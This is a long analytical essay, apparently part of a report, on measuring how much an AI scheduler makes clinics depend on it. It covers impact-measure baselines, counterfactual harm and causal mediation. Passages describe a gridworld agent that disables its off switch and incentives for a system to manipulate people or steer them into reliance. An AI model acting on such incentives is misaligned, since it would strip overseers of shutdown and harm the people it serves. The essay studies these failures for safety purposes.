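Another gridworld experiment is directly relevant to the reason for limiting dependence. People will switch the agent off before it reaches its goal unless it first disables the switch. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when relative reachability and attainable utility penalised only losses, but not when they penalised any change, including gains. This is probably because the agent does nothing in the baseline and is switched off. Disabling the switch therefore leaves it with more options than it has in the baseline, and a penalty on losses ignores that gain.

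The agent left the switch alone under every penalty that used the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues had no results for the stepwise baseline here. They note that the failure did not occur in another gridworld, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. They also warn that penalising gains can prevent an agent from making desirable changes.

This result depends on the measure of deviation as much as on the baseline. For the clinics, penalizing only increases in d seems natural, since few people would want to punish a system for making itself easier to replace. But d measures the loss from a suspension, not whether anyone can still carry one out, so a system could disable the clinics' off switch without changing d. The specification would need a separate rule against that.

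### Delayed effects

On these results the stepwise baseline looks best, and Krakovna and colleagues favoured it when they revised their paper in 2019. But it can miss effects that take more than one step to appear. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, the fall is already part of the baseline.

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. The analyst uses a model to run the world forward from the actual state and from the baseline state, with the system taking the null action in both, and compares the two futures. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every future step and take a weighted average. If the difference in dependence cost k years from now is Δₖ, the charge is

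(1 − γ) × (Δ₀ + γΔ₁ + γ²Δ₂ + …),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later years less weight.

Suppose the scheduler has to take over the clinics' telephone booking line to install itself. If it still holds the line at the end of the year, the clinics will dismiss the staff who used to answer it, adding 2 to the next year's cost. Under the plain stepwise baseline, the takeover gets no penalty, because nothing has changed yet. With a rollout and a γ of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.95. On the same scale, an ordinary push of 0.5, which has its full effect at once and then fades, would get a penalty of about 0.26. The 0.5 in the earlier table covers only its effect in the current year.

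Rollouts predict delayed effects, but they give the system no reason to prevent them later. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) shows this with two examples. In one, an agent must open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, strangers may come in, or, in the future-tasks paper's version, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts this when the agent opens the door, and the agent receives the penalty then. The open door then becomes the default, so the agent receives no further penalty for leaving it open and no reward for closing it.

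In the other example, an agent drives along a straight road towards its destination. It has to accelerate first, and then the car keeps a constant speed unless the agent acts. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. From then on, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, and the agent would probably be penalized for braking. The inaction baseline handles both cases correctly because it compares the outcome with a world where the door is closed and the car has never moved. The agent is therefore penalized until it closes the door, and it has a reason to stop at the light.

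The same is true of the telephone line. Once the system has been penalized 0.95 for the takeover, the coming dismissals count as happening anyway under the stepwise baseline. The system could prevent them by returning the line, but it would gain nothing. Under the inaction baseline, it would be penalized 2 the next year and 1.8 the year after, and it could avoid both penalties by returning the line in time. A regulator who reapproved the system every year using the stepwise baseline would miss the same growth.

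The gap matters more when the delayed effect depends on how people react. Alexander Turner, who developed attainable utility with colleagues, discussed this in a post, *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*. An agent that is penalised for everything people do has a reason to control them. But if it isn't penalised for their reactions to its own conduct, it can get people to do what it would have been penalised for doing itself. Krakovna commented that the stepwise comparison doesn't penalise those reactions, which gives the agent an incentive to manipulate people. This gap is serious here because nearly all dependence on AI arises through somebody's decision to use it.

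### Krakovna's proposed repair

Krakovna concluded that the stepwise baseline fails on delayed effects for the same reason that it avoids offsetting. It restarts from the actual world at every step, so the agent never has a reason to undo anything it has done. But some offsetting is desirable, and none of the three baselines can distinguish an action the agent should undo, such as opening the door only to get to the store, from one it should not, such as saving the vase, which was the point of the task.

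She proposes returning to the inaction baseline, which encourages both kinds of offsetting, and using the task reward to prevent the bad kind. The agent would receive a reward at every step on which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for taking it off the belt. It would then lose more reward by breaking the vase than it would gain by avoiding the penalty. For the clinics, this means giving a reward for every month in which receptionists can still balance a rota by hand, instead of a single reward when they finish the training.

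Where designers can't write such a reward, Krakovna's post suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward, with rollouts at each restart to catch delayed effects. Once the training had reduced the cost to 1.8, the comparison would restart from 1.8, and the agent would be penalized for making staff dependent again. This assumes rewards are rare. A vendor with a monthly subscription earns a reward every month, and restarting the baseline that often would bring back most of the stepwise baseline's problems.

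Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections to rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other harm in those states. Many tasks, such as scheduling appointments, are never complete. An agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task also has a new reason to avoid being switched off. This last objection is the most damaging for a rule meant to keep the off switch usable.

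They suggest using a causal diagram instead. The agent could not undo effects that follow from achieving the goal, such as receptionists' new skills, but it could undo everything else, including its takeover of the telephone line. That would draw the distinction in the right place, but only if the task has a definite goal and someone can supply the diagram. They consider offsetting an unsolved problem that requires a new baseline.

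Krakovna largely agrees. She told AXRP that she no longer thinks the stepwise baseline is a good idea, but that she has no good answer for what should replace it. Others still use it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) chose it because it doesn't penalise the same action more than once and gives no penalty to an agent that does nothing. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) also compare each action with a cautious alternative at the same step, and they adjust the weight on the penalty as failures occur. For agents built on language models, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied side effects when evaluating agents, not when training them. The choice of baseline is therefore about as unsettled as it was in 2021.

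### Time inconsistency

Within days of Krakovna's post, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong published another objection, this one about time-inconsistency. An agent is time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later. Outside a few special settings, time-inconsistency is a sign of flawed incentives, because others can exploit the agent for free reward.

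In his example, a robot on a grid earns a reward for standing on a blue button. Its penalty depends on how much each move changes its ability to reach a red button, which it has no reason to press. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 moves but passes close to the red one, so the penalty is large. A detour of 46 moves has a smaller penalty but delays the reward. Suppose the red button is to the south, and the robot can freely block itself from moving south for a while. It incurs one penalty for the block, then walks directly to the blue button with no further penalty, because none of its moves now changes how soon it could reach the red one. The robot has reduced its penalty by blocking a move it was never going to make.

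*Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* applies its argument to all three baselines. With the starting-state and inaction baselines, the comparison robot stays where it began, seven squares from the red button. The real robot can avoid the penalty for coming closer by making sure that it couldn't reach the button in fewer than seven turns. Changing the baseline therefore doesn't solve the problem. Turner replied that such self-restriction can be welcome if an agent gains a narrow ability where it might otherwise have gained a general one.

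The inconsistency arises because the penalty depends on the best the robot could do with its available actions. A penalty based only on the state of the clinics, such as how many receptionists can write a rota and whether records can be moved, would avoid this problem, but a penalty on the system's *ability* to increase dependence would not. The scheduler could reduce that penalty by permanently giving up the option to message staff at night, which it had never used, while still steering them during the day. The same might happen if an analyst calculated the value of keeping the system running by assuming that it would always serve the clinics as well as it could.

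### Chance events and model error

When chance events are involved, doing nothing can lead to many different outcomes, and the analyst has to decide which to use as the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not interfere when the person knocks over the vase, and it should not break the vase itself the other nine times. An average over all ten cases can't capture both requirements, so they would compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing and the chance events had been the same.

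Suppose the clinics face a 10 per cent chance of a nursing shortage in year three, which would lead them to adopt more of the system and add 1 to the cost, with or without a push. The average inaction baseline is then 4.268. If the shortage occurs, the actual cost is 6.523 and the charge is 2.255, of which 0.9 is due to the shortage. If it doesn't occur, the charge is 1.255, which is 0.1 too low. The charge averages 1.355, which is correct, but it is wrong in both cases. If the baseline includes the shortage exactly when it actually occurs, the charge is 1.355 either way. Krakovna and colleagues can do this in a simulation by reusing the same random numbers, but they don't know how to do it elsewhere. An analyst could add a shortage that everyone noticed to the baseline, but not every manager's change of mind.

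Lindner and colleagues prefer to compare probabilities, following an earlier suggestion by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. In a chaotic environment, even a harmless action can lead to a very different history, so a penalty based on one comparison history might stop the agent from acting at all. Probabilities are enough to prove before deployment that a system is unlikely to add much dependence. But holding a particular system responsible for what happened to particular clinics requires comparing two worlds with the same chance events.

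The baselines also differ in how much they rely on the world model. The starting-state baseline needs no model, since the clinics can measure d at deployment. The inaction baseline for year three requires simulating 36 monthly steps of a world that nobody can observe. With a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, the guarantee from the first section falls to about 70 per cent. The stepwise baseline starts from the clinics as they are and needs only one step, so the guarantee is 99 per cent. Adding a three-year rollout to catch delayed effects requires 36 steps again, although the clinics can later check part of that forecast against what happens.

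## What counts as the system doing nothing

The £1.355 million charge under the inaction baseline is based on a null action in which the scheduler still fills the clinics' rotas but stops pushing staff to hand over more tasks. In Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, by contrast, the null action has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. With that definition, the clinics' charge more than triples.

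Whether an agent is off, standing still or was never built rarely matters in a gridworld, because nobody there relies on it. In the sushi gridworld, for example, the sushi travels along its belt and the person eats it in all three cases. Clinics that have organised their work around an AI scheduler would fare very differently in each case.

### Five readings of the null action

The largest charge comes from assuming that nobody ever deployed the system. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* models this case by giving the world without the agent its own transition probabilities, separate from those for any action the agent could take. If the clinics had never had the scheduler, there would be nothing to suspend, so the baseline cost is zero and the charge is the full 5.523. That includes the 2 the clinics started with, which may have come from dismissing booking clerks before the launch.

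Suppose instead that the operator switches the system off on the first day and leaves it off. Adoption stops, because nobody hands work to a system that isn't running. In this case d is what the clinics are still losing each month for lack of the system, and it falls by a fifth each year, from 2 to 1.6, 1.28 and 1.024. The charge is 4.499. If the operator switches the system off for the last year only, as the stepwise baseline requires, d falls from 4.47 to 3.576 and the charge is 1.947, of which 1.447 comes from the year's adoption and 0.5 from the system's push.

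A system can also be installed but idle. Lindner and colleagues note that this differs from never deploying it, because an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. Naiff and Goel give an empty string of text as an example of an idle output. Similarly, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes asking an AI model what would happen if someone immediately deleted its output. If the clinics had signed contracts for the first year's expansion and carried it out before noticing that the scheduler was producing nothing, the cost would rise to 2.8, then fall to 2.24 and 1.792, for a charge of 3.731. But these figures depend on a guess about how long the clinics would wait. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that if an imagined scenario contradicts the model's training data, any probability could appear valid. The clinics face a milder version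 of this problem, since three years of records from a working scheduler contain little evidence about what would happen if it produced nothing.

In the two remaining readings, the clinics still have a scheduling service. Either the system serves them without encouraging dependence, as assumed in the previous section, or a rival product replaces it.

| What "doing nothing" means | Baseline cost in year three | Charge |
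|---|---|---|
| Never deployed | 0 | 5.523 |
| Off from the start | 1.024 | 4.499 |
| Installed but idle | 1.792 | 3.731 |
| Off for the last year only | 3.576 | 1.947 |
| Serving without encouraging dependence | 4.168 | 1.355 |
| Replaced by an equally pushy rival, counting dependence on any AI | 5.523 | 0 |

With neutral service as the null action, the three baselines gave charges from £0.5 million to £3.523 million, a spread of about £3 million. With the inaction baseline fixed, changing the null action from neutral service to "never deployed" changes the charge by nearly £4.2 million. The choice of null action therefore affects the charge more than the choice of baseline here, and needs at least as much care.

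The larger estimates of the system's effect also include the effects of other people's decisions. A comparison with "never deployed" attributes to the system the effects of the vendor's decision to sell it, and a comparison with "off from the start" attributes to it the effects of every clinic's decision to adopt more of it. A comparison with neutral service comes closest to isolating the system's actions, although it still includes the extra adoption that followed from earlier pushes.

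### Dependence on this system or on any AI

Suppose that without this vendor, the clinics would have bought a rival's AI scheduler that steered staff just as strongly. Suppose also that changing products takes more than a month, so a one-month suspension causes the same loss whether or not rivals are on sale. If the vendor had never sold its scheduler, dependence on that product would be zero, so the charge is 5.523. The charge is zero if we instead measure the loss from having no AI scheduling at all, because that loss would be 5.523 with or without the vendor.

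Both figures are correct. A regulator needs the first if it may have to withdraw one faulty product, and the second if it worries that clinics can no longer schedule without AI or that all the products share a flaw.

The suspension has to cover the same products in both the actual and comparison worlds. If clinics could change products within a day, suspending this scheduler alone might cost them very little. A vendor could take that low figure as the actual cost and subtract the comparison world's cost of losing every AI scheduler. The charge would then be negative even if the product had made clinics much more dependent on AI.

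The charge for dependence on any AI also varies with what the rival would have done. If the rival would not have steered anyone, the baseline cost is 4.168 and the charge is 1.355, the same as for neutral service. If the rival would have added 0.8 a year instead of 0.5, the baseline cost is 6.336 and the system receives a credit of 0.813 because it steers people less than the rival would have. Whether a rival's likely conduct should excuse the system is part of a wider problem about outcomes with several causes, each sufficient on its own.

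### When doing nothing does harm

Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would crash the car. The stepwise baseline therefore doesn't penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Slides from a talk by Krakovna, hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), list bad default outcomes as an open question for the stepwise baseline, along with how to define inaction outside toy environments.

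The inaction baseline doesn't necessarily help. Lindner and colleagues point out that if an agent takes over the wheel from a human while the car is moving, doing nothing from the start also ends in a crash. Naiff and Goel extend this concern to any task where a sudden interruption does harm.

Scheduling becomes such a task once clinics depend on the system. Suppose the scheduler double-books a hundred patients and their appointments fall through. If the clinics would have lost the same appointments with the scheduler off, a comparison with switching it off shows no damage. The comparison allows more damage as the clinics become more dependent on the system. At deployment, the system could do nearly £2 million of damage a month and still leave the clinics better off than a suspension would. By the end of year three, it could do nearly £5.5 million a month.

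Defining "doing nothing" as switching the system off is also circular, because the rule is meant to limit the harm that switching it off would cause. If that harm is already large, switching the system off can't serve as a harmless point of comparison.

For the car, Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better kind of inaction, such as following the road, but add that it can be hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest having experts design a policy they know to be safe, which takes time and isn't always feasible. In the comments on Vika's post, Turner proposed training a deliberately "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens. For the scheduler, the equivalent of following the road is filling the rotas competently without promoting itself, which is the neutral-service reading.

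This gives up a baseline that doesn't depend on what should happen, which the side-effects researchers wanted to keep. Krakovna explained in the same comments that the baseline represents what happens by default because specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each environment. A default baseline works for a vase on a belt, but it is hard to see how anyone could define competent, neutral scheduling without deciding what a scheduler should do.

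### Default actions and default utilities

Researchers who try to define harm face the same choice. On the most widely accepted account, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. The difficulty is what "without it" means. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, make the answer an input to the question. Whoever asks about harm must specify a default action, and then

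harm = max(0, value under the default action − actual value).

If nobody can be sure what would have happened under the default, the formula uses an average over the possibilities, given what did happen.

The default can be something other than doing nothing. Suppose an untreated patient dies. If a bystander with no duty of care declined to help, the natural default is no treatment, so the bystander failed to benefit the patient but did no harm. If clinical guidelines required a doctor to treat the patient, the default is treatment, so the doctor did harm by withholding it. To judge whether a drug itself is harmful, researchers usually compare it with a placebo. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default. They compare the choice to choosing a control group in a trial, which the formula for a treatment effect also leaves to the researcher.

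Suppose the vendor suspends service to Clinic B from the second section. The harm is £30,000 a month (the clinic's dependence cost) if the default is continued service, but £10,000 a month (its impairment) if the default is never having sold the service. Choosing between the two defaults amounts to deciding whether the clinic was entitled to keep the benefit.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead. As in Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, an event harms people only if it leaves them below this level of well-being. The default can depend on what people have come to expect. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. Someone who keeps a set of golf clubs does not normally harm the friend who might have received them. But if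 a professional golfer has bought his caddy new clubs every season and keeps this season's set, the caddy can plausibly claim harm. Beckers and colleagues give no method for setting the default and accept that reasonable people will disagree about it.

The two approaches give different results when a system does what is normal. If every scheduler on the market steers staff, and a regulator takes market practice as the default action, then the system's conduct matches the default and none of the rise in dependence is attributed to it. Beckers and colleagues raise a similar objection with the example of a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, severe allergic reaction. They argue that the doctor clearly harmed the patient, even though prescribing the drug was the default action. Richens and colleagues consider a similar case and answer that the question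 is really about the drug, so the default should be no treatment. This gives the right result, but it requires changing the default to suit the question.

A default utility avoids this problem but can hide the system's contribution. Suppose steering adds 0.5 to the clinics' dependence cost, while a training programme they had planned anyway removes 0.5. The cost ends at its normal level, so a default utility set at that level shows no harm, even though the steering added 0.5 compared with neutral service. A default action is therefore better for a rule about the system's own conduct, provided that market practice doesn't determine that action.

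The list of possible actions matters as much as the default. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in eight seconds. It steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer assumes that drivers need ten seconds to respond to an alert, so it has programmed the car to consider only hitting the fence or not intervening. Hitting the fence was the better of the two. Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he could have avoided both collisions. If he is right about his driving, adding the alert to the model changes the verdict on whether the car harmed him. A scheduler's vendor could similarly use a world model that contains only "steer staff" and "switch off". Steering would look helpful because the model left out the option of serving the clinics without steering staff.

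### Safe shifts in recommender systems

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that people see, offer the closest worked example of a neutral default. Their choices can change what people like, and a system that maximises long-term engagement has an incentive to make people easier to please. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues looked for a way to detect such changes before deployment. They list a few "safe shifts" that designers have some reason to trust, and flag any recommender whose effects differ greatly from them, without trying to define good changes.

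One safe shift is no change from people's initial preferences. This works like the starting-state baseline and has the same flaw, since people's tastes change even without the system. The other is the "natural" shift, ideally the way preferences would develop if people could see and consider all the available content. Nobody can collect such data, so Carroll and colleagues substitute a recommender that picks items at random, which still influences people but isn't optimized for any goal.

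The distance from a safe shift is based on the items a person chose under the recommender being tested. It is the total value of those items to the person now, minus the value the items would have had to the same person after the safe shift. The distance is large if someone loves what the system serves but would have cared little for it after a natural shift.

The test used simulated users, because nobody can observe real people's preferences directly. These users behaved more predictably when they held certain preferences, so a recommender could raise engagement by shifting them toward those preferences. A recommender trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, −0.08 when judged by users' initial preferences and −1.09 when judged by their natural ones, for a total of 6.33. One trained on all three scores equally had a total of 16.05. Much of that improvement is unsurprising,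 since the second recommender was trained to raise the total. Its engagement score was 5.28, about 30 per cent lower than the first recommender's.

Those figures came from training and scoring with full knowledge of how the simulated users' preferences changed, which no real designer would have. Carroll and colleagues repeated the test with a model that had learned about users only from records of what they saw and chose, and this result matters more for safety proofs. The model's estimates ranked the two recommenders correctly, but the estimated total for the worse one, which was trained only for engagement, was 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that real users are more complicated, and that they set up the simulation so that manipulating users would benefit the recommender.

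A regulator could apply only part of this idea to the scheduler, because a random list of videos is still usable but a random rota would close a clinic. The neutral version would have to keep filling rotas properly and randomise only the prompts shown to staff. Even then, the vendor writes the prompts, and if they all invite staff to hand over another task, showing them in random order still steers staff towards relying on the system. A fair list would include prompts to export the clinic's records or to practise writing a rota by hand.

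### Who could set the default

The vendor knows best what its system could do instead, but it also has the strongest reason to choose a flattering comparison. By choosing among the readings above, it could report any charge from zero to £5.523 million for the same clinics in the same year.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) limits the choice of what counts as doing nothing. It proposes a form of insurance that prices an AI agent's actions before the agent takes them. For each action, a contract specifies a safe default, the least committing action that serves the same purpose. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and for paying an invoice it is drafting the payment for someone to approve. The charge is the risk of the action minus the risk of its default, with a minimum of zero. The operator can't pick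 a different default after seeing the charge. Chen doesn't claim that this charge is the only correct one, since it also depends on other inputs, such as the model of the environment and what the agent does next.

Fixing the default in advance would also help with dependence, but Chen's way of choosing the default would not. A safe default keeps the action's purpose, and when a system steers people toward relying on it, that purpose is the problem. For example, if the system invites a receptionist to hand over the Saturday rota, the safe default would be the least committing version of that invitation, which would still encourage the receptionist to hand over the rota.

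The clinics' expectations are a flawed standard because the system changes them. They may seem more legitimate because the clinics bear the consequences, and the tipping and caddy examples show that expectations do affect what people are owed. Suppose that when the clinics' managers signed the contract, they expected the dependence cost to reach 4 by year three. Measured against that expectation, the charge would be 1.523. By year three, they have seen how the scheduler behaves and expect it to continue, so they predict 5.523. Measured against that prediction, the charge is zero, even though the steering has continued.

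Managers' expectations at signing are a better guide to how much notice a vendor owes its customers before it ends a service than to how much dependence the system caused. Many managers would never have thought about how dependent they would become, those who had might disagree, and the vendor's sales team would have influenced them all. If an analyst used only these expectations as the baseline, a vendor could even reduce the dependence attributed to its system by warning customers that they would become very dependent.

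A neutral-service standard has fewer problems because it keeps the clinics running in the comparison world and charges the system mainly for its own conduct. But deciding what is neutral is difficult. A reminder about an unfilled shift could be good service or a push to hand over the rota. If a regulator accepted half of the scheduler's pushing as ordinary service, the inaction charge would fall by half, to about £680,000.

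Vendors could also exploit a standard that listed permitted features. Instead of prompting staff to hand over the Saturday rota, a vendor could make the takeover a default setting. If the regulator counted that setting as part of the ordinary product, the comparison world would include it too, and the charge would fall even though the clinics were no less dependent. A standard that described results would be harder to evade. It might require the system to fill the rotas on time, let staff take back any task within a week, and take over new tasks only when a manager asks.

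The most defensible arrangement is for a regulator to write such a standard before deployment, after consulting both the clinics and the vendor. The regulator would have to revise it as the product changed, because a definition of neutral service for a program that fills rotas doesn't settle what neutral service would be once the program also answers the telephone.

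## Tracing effects that pass through people's decisions

Three years of steering added £1.355 million to the clinics' dependence cost, compared with the null action of neutral service. This is a total effect, so it includes every way the steering changed the cost. Part of it arose when receptionists accepted the system's prompts and handed over tasks. Another part arose later, when managers whose staff already relied on the system chose to extend it to more of their work. A regulator who wants to treat the managers' choices differently can't do so from the total alone.

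A total effect can also mislead about how good an action was. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI that recommends sepsis treatments to a clinician, who may override it. Suppose the patient would have recovered if the AI had recommended a different treatment. That may be because the other treatment was better, or because it was so unsuitable that the clinician would have overridden it and chosen a third. The total effect could be the same in both cases.

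### Direct and indirect effects

In statistics, mediation analysis divides an effect according to the route it takes. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, explain it with a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and gave 552 others a booklet of tips. The researchers expected the workshops to reduce depression, partly by helping people find work. That would make employment a mediator, a variable on the route from cause to outcome.

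Let A be 1 for the workshops and 0 for the booklet. M(1) and M(0) are a person's employment status in each case, and Y(a, m) is how depressed the person would be with treatment a and employment status m. The key quantity, Y(1, M(0)), mixes the two cases. It is the outcome for someone invited to the workshops who has the employment status that they would have had with the booklet. The two parts of the effect are then:

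- natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))
- natural indirect effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

Researchers average both effects over everyone in the study. They add up to the total effect, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), because the mixed term cancels. They are called "natural" because each person's mediator takes the value it would have had in one of the two cases, whereas a *controlled* direct effect is calculated with the mediator set to the same value for everyone.

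For the clinics, A is steering, M is how much managers adopt each year, and Y is the dependence cost at the end of year three. Without steering, adoption would have added 1.2, 1.28 and 1.352. If the steering continues but adoption stays at those values, the cost goes

2 → 3.3 → 4.42 → 5.388.

The direct effect is therefore 5.388 − 4.168 = 1.22, and the indirect effect is 5.523 − 5.388 = 0.135. The split differs for each year's steering:

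| Steering in | Effect on year-three cost | With later adoption at baseline | Through extra adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.405 | 0.320 | 0.085 |
| Year 2 | 0.450 | 0.400 | 0.050 |
| Year 3 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Total | 1.355 | 1.220 | 0.135 |

Extra adoption accounts for only a tenth of the total effect after three years, but its share grows because managers have more time to respond to the earliest steering. If the system kept steering indefinitely, the total effect would approach 5 and the direct effect 2.5, so half of the total would pass through managers' choices.

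"Direct" here means only that the effect did not pass through extra adoption by managers. Receptionists also made choices when they accepted the prompts, and the 1.22 includes the effects of those choices. If prompts work only by persuading staff, an analyst who treated the receptionists' decisions as the mediator would find no direct effect.

A path-specific effect extends the same idea to any set of routes. The analyst marks some of the arrows in a causal diagram. The change in the cause travels along the marked arrows, while every other arrow carries the value it would have had without the change. In the job-search trial, for example, workshops might raise people's confidence, which might both help them find work and directly lift their mood. An analyst could isolate the effect that reached employment without passing through confidence.

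### Interaction between the routes

The effects of steering and adoption can be separated cleanly for the clinics only because their model is linear, so the two effects add. Doing the calculation in the other order gives the same answer. If the system never steered anyone but managers adopted as much as they actually did, the cost would reach 4.303, again 0.135 above the baseline.

Now suppose that each newly adopted task gives the system another opportunity to steer staff, so that steering adds half of whatever managers adopt that year. The total effect rises to 1.826. Steering with adoption at its baseline values accounts for 1.572 of this, and extra adoption without steering would account for 0.169. The remaining 0.085 requires both, because the extra adoption gave the system more opportunities to steer staff.

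Steen and Vansteelandt show that the mathematics doesn't determine whether this last part is direct or indirect. The definitions above count it as indirect, which makes the indirect effect 0.254. An equally valid pair of definitions counts it as direct, which reduces the indirect effect to 0.169. Real clinics probably resemble this version more than the linear one, so a rule that held a system responsible only for direct effects would have to specify which definitions it used.

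### Several agents acting over time

The clinic model treats all the managers as one mediator. In practice, the system and the people keep responding to each other, and the number of causal paths from the first action to the outcome can grow exponentially. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides an action's effect into the part that passes through the later actions of all the agents, human or artificial, and the part that passes through the state of the world.

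They start with a recorded history and ask what would have happened if one action had been different. This requires three values of the outcome:

- y is what actually happened.
- y₁ is the expected outcome if the action had been different and everything else had followed from it.
- y₂ is the expected outcome if the original action had stayed in place, but every agent had later acted as it would have after the different action.

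The total counterfactual effect is y₁ − y. The total agent-specific effect is y₂ − y, the change due to the agents' later actions alone. The reverse state-specific effect is y₂ − y₁, the change from undoing the action's influence on the state while keeping those later actions. The theorem is

total counterfactual effect = total agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect.

The whole effect equals the effect that passes through the agents minus the change that would result if the action had not passed through the state. In symbols, y₁ − y = (y₂ − y) − (y₂ − y₁), which is true by arithmetic. Estimating y₂ is difficult because no one ever observes it.

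In the clinic example, suppose only the managers respond, and the different action is three years without steering. The cost is 5.523 with steering (y) and 4.168 without it (y₁). If the steering had continued but managers had adopted as they would have without it, the cost would have been 5.388 (y₂). Removing the steering therefore has a total effect of −1.355. By the theorem, −0.135 of this is through the managers and −1.22 is through the state of the clinics.

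The 2024 paper's main example is a simulated sepsis patient whose treatment failed. At step 10, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had instead given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an estimated 82 per cent chance of success. The agent-specific effect was about 0.374 and the reverse state-specific effect about −0.446. So 45.6 per cent of the effect ran through what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards, and 54.4 per cent through the patient's condition. The Shapley value, a rule for sharing a total among contributors, assigned more of the 45.6 per cent to the AI's responses than to the clinician's.

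Adding the ordinary state-specific effect is simpler than subtracting the reverse effect, but the sum can be wrong because the state and the agents' actions interact, as in the nonlinear clinics. The ordinary effect changes the action but keeps everyone's later actions as they were. Triantafyllou and colleagues found a case where the sum was wrong in a gridworld where a language model instructed two agents delivering objects.

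The gridworld also shows why a system should not be exempt from responsibility for effects that pass through others. The language model could not move anything itself, so when the researchers changed one of its instructions, the entire effect ran through the agents' later actions. A scheduler that only sends messages is in the same position, so the exemption would cover everything it did.

Ordinary path-specific effects can miss responses like these. In the 2023 paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues imagine a clinician who ignores the AI's recommendations but takes over whenever the patient becomes critical. A path-specific effect that prevents the AI's treatment from changing the patient's condition gives this clinician's response a value of zero, even if the treatment made the patient critical. Clinic managers may behave similarly. Many never see the prompts to receptionists, but they notice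 that nobody can write a rota any more and renew the contract for that reason.

In simulations, the part of the AI's effect that ran through the clinician also shrank as the clinician's trust in the AI grew. The 2024 paper, which examined 8,728 alternative actions in failed treatments, found that this part reached zero when the clinician never overrode the AI. A clinician who never intervenes can't transmit any effect. For dependence, this means people's measured share falls as they stop checking the system, whatever led them to stop.

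### Assumptions behind the sepsis figures

Different causal models can fit the same records but give different counterfactuals. To get a single answer, Triantafyllou and colleagues make two assumptions about "noise", the unobserved factors that affect each variable.

They first assume that the noise in each variable is independent of the noise in every other. For the clinics, this would mean that whatever makes a manager keen to adopt the system is unrelated to whatever makes receptionists forget how to write rotas. A staff shortage would break this assumption by causing both, unless the model included it as a variable.

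The second assumption is weak noise monotonicity. It requires an ordering of each variable's possible values such that more noise never moves the variable down the ordering, whatever values its causes take. If the noise is a manager's keenness, a keener manager must adopt at least as much as a less keen one, both with steering and without it. The assumption fails if steering persuades some managers but annoys others enough to reverse which of them adopts more. Records can't be used to test the assumption, because a model that satisfies it can reproduce the probabilities of any decision process of this kind.

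The analyst also has to choose the ordering. In a simple game with known answers, the 2023 paper found that a wrong ordering could cause large errors, although exactly reversing the right one caused relatively small errors. The 2024 paper repeated the sepsis analysis with five other orderings and found similar average results. This is mildly reassuring, but nobody knows the true counterfactuals in that simulator, so agreement among the orderings doesn't show that any of them is right. The 45.6 per cent figure is best read as a demonstration of the method on one simulated patient.

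### Removing the incentive to create reliance

A designer could also use path-specific effects in training, before any dependence arises. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to build agents that have no reason to influence certain parts of the world. On a causal diagram, an agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if a path runs from its action through that variable to its reward. Suppose a vendor trains its scheduler to maximise the number of tasks it handles. If a prompt makes receptionists rely on the system more, they hand over more tasks and the reward rises, so the system has an incentive to control their reliance.

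Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" if it is both subtle (designers find it hard to specify a reward for it) and manipulable (deliberate influence on it can easily do harm). Their examples include political beliefs and users' preferences. Human reliance seems delicate too. Clinics want their staff to rely on the scheduler to some extent, but nobody could specify the right amount for every receptionist, and a system that tried to increase reliance could leave a clinic unable to open.

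Their remedy is to train the agent on a path-specific objective. Let Z be the delicate state, a the action the agent is considering, and a₀ a default action. The agent's score for a is

U(a, Z(a₀)),

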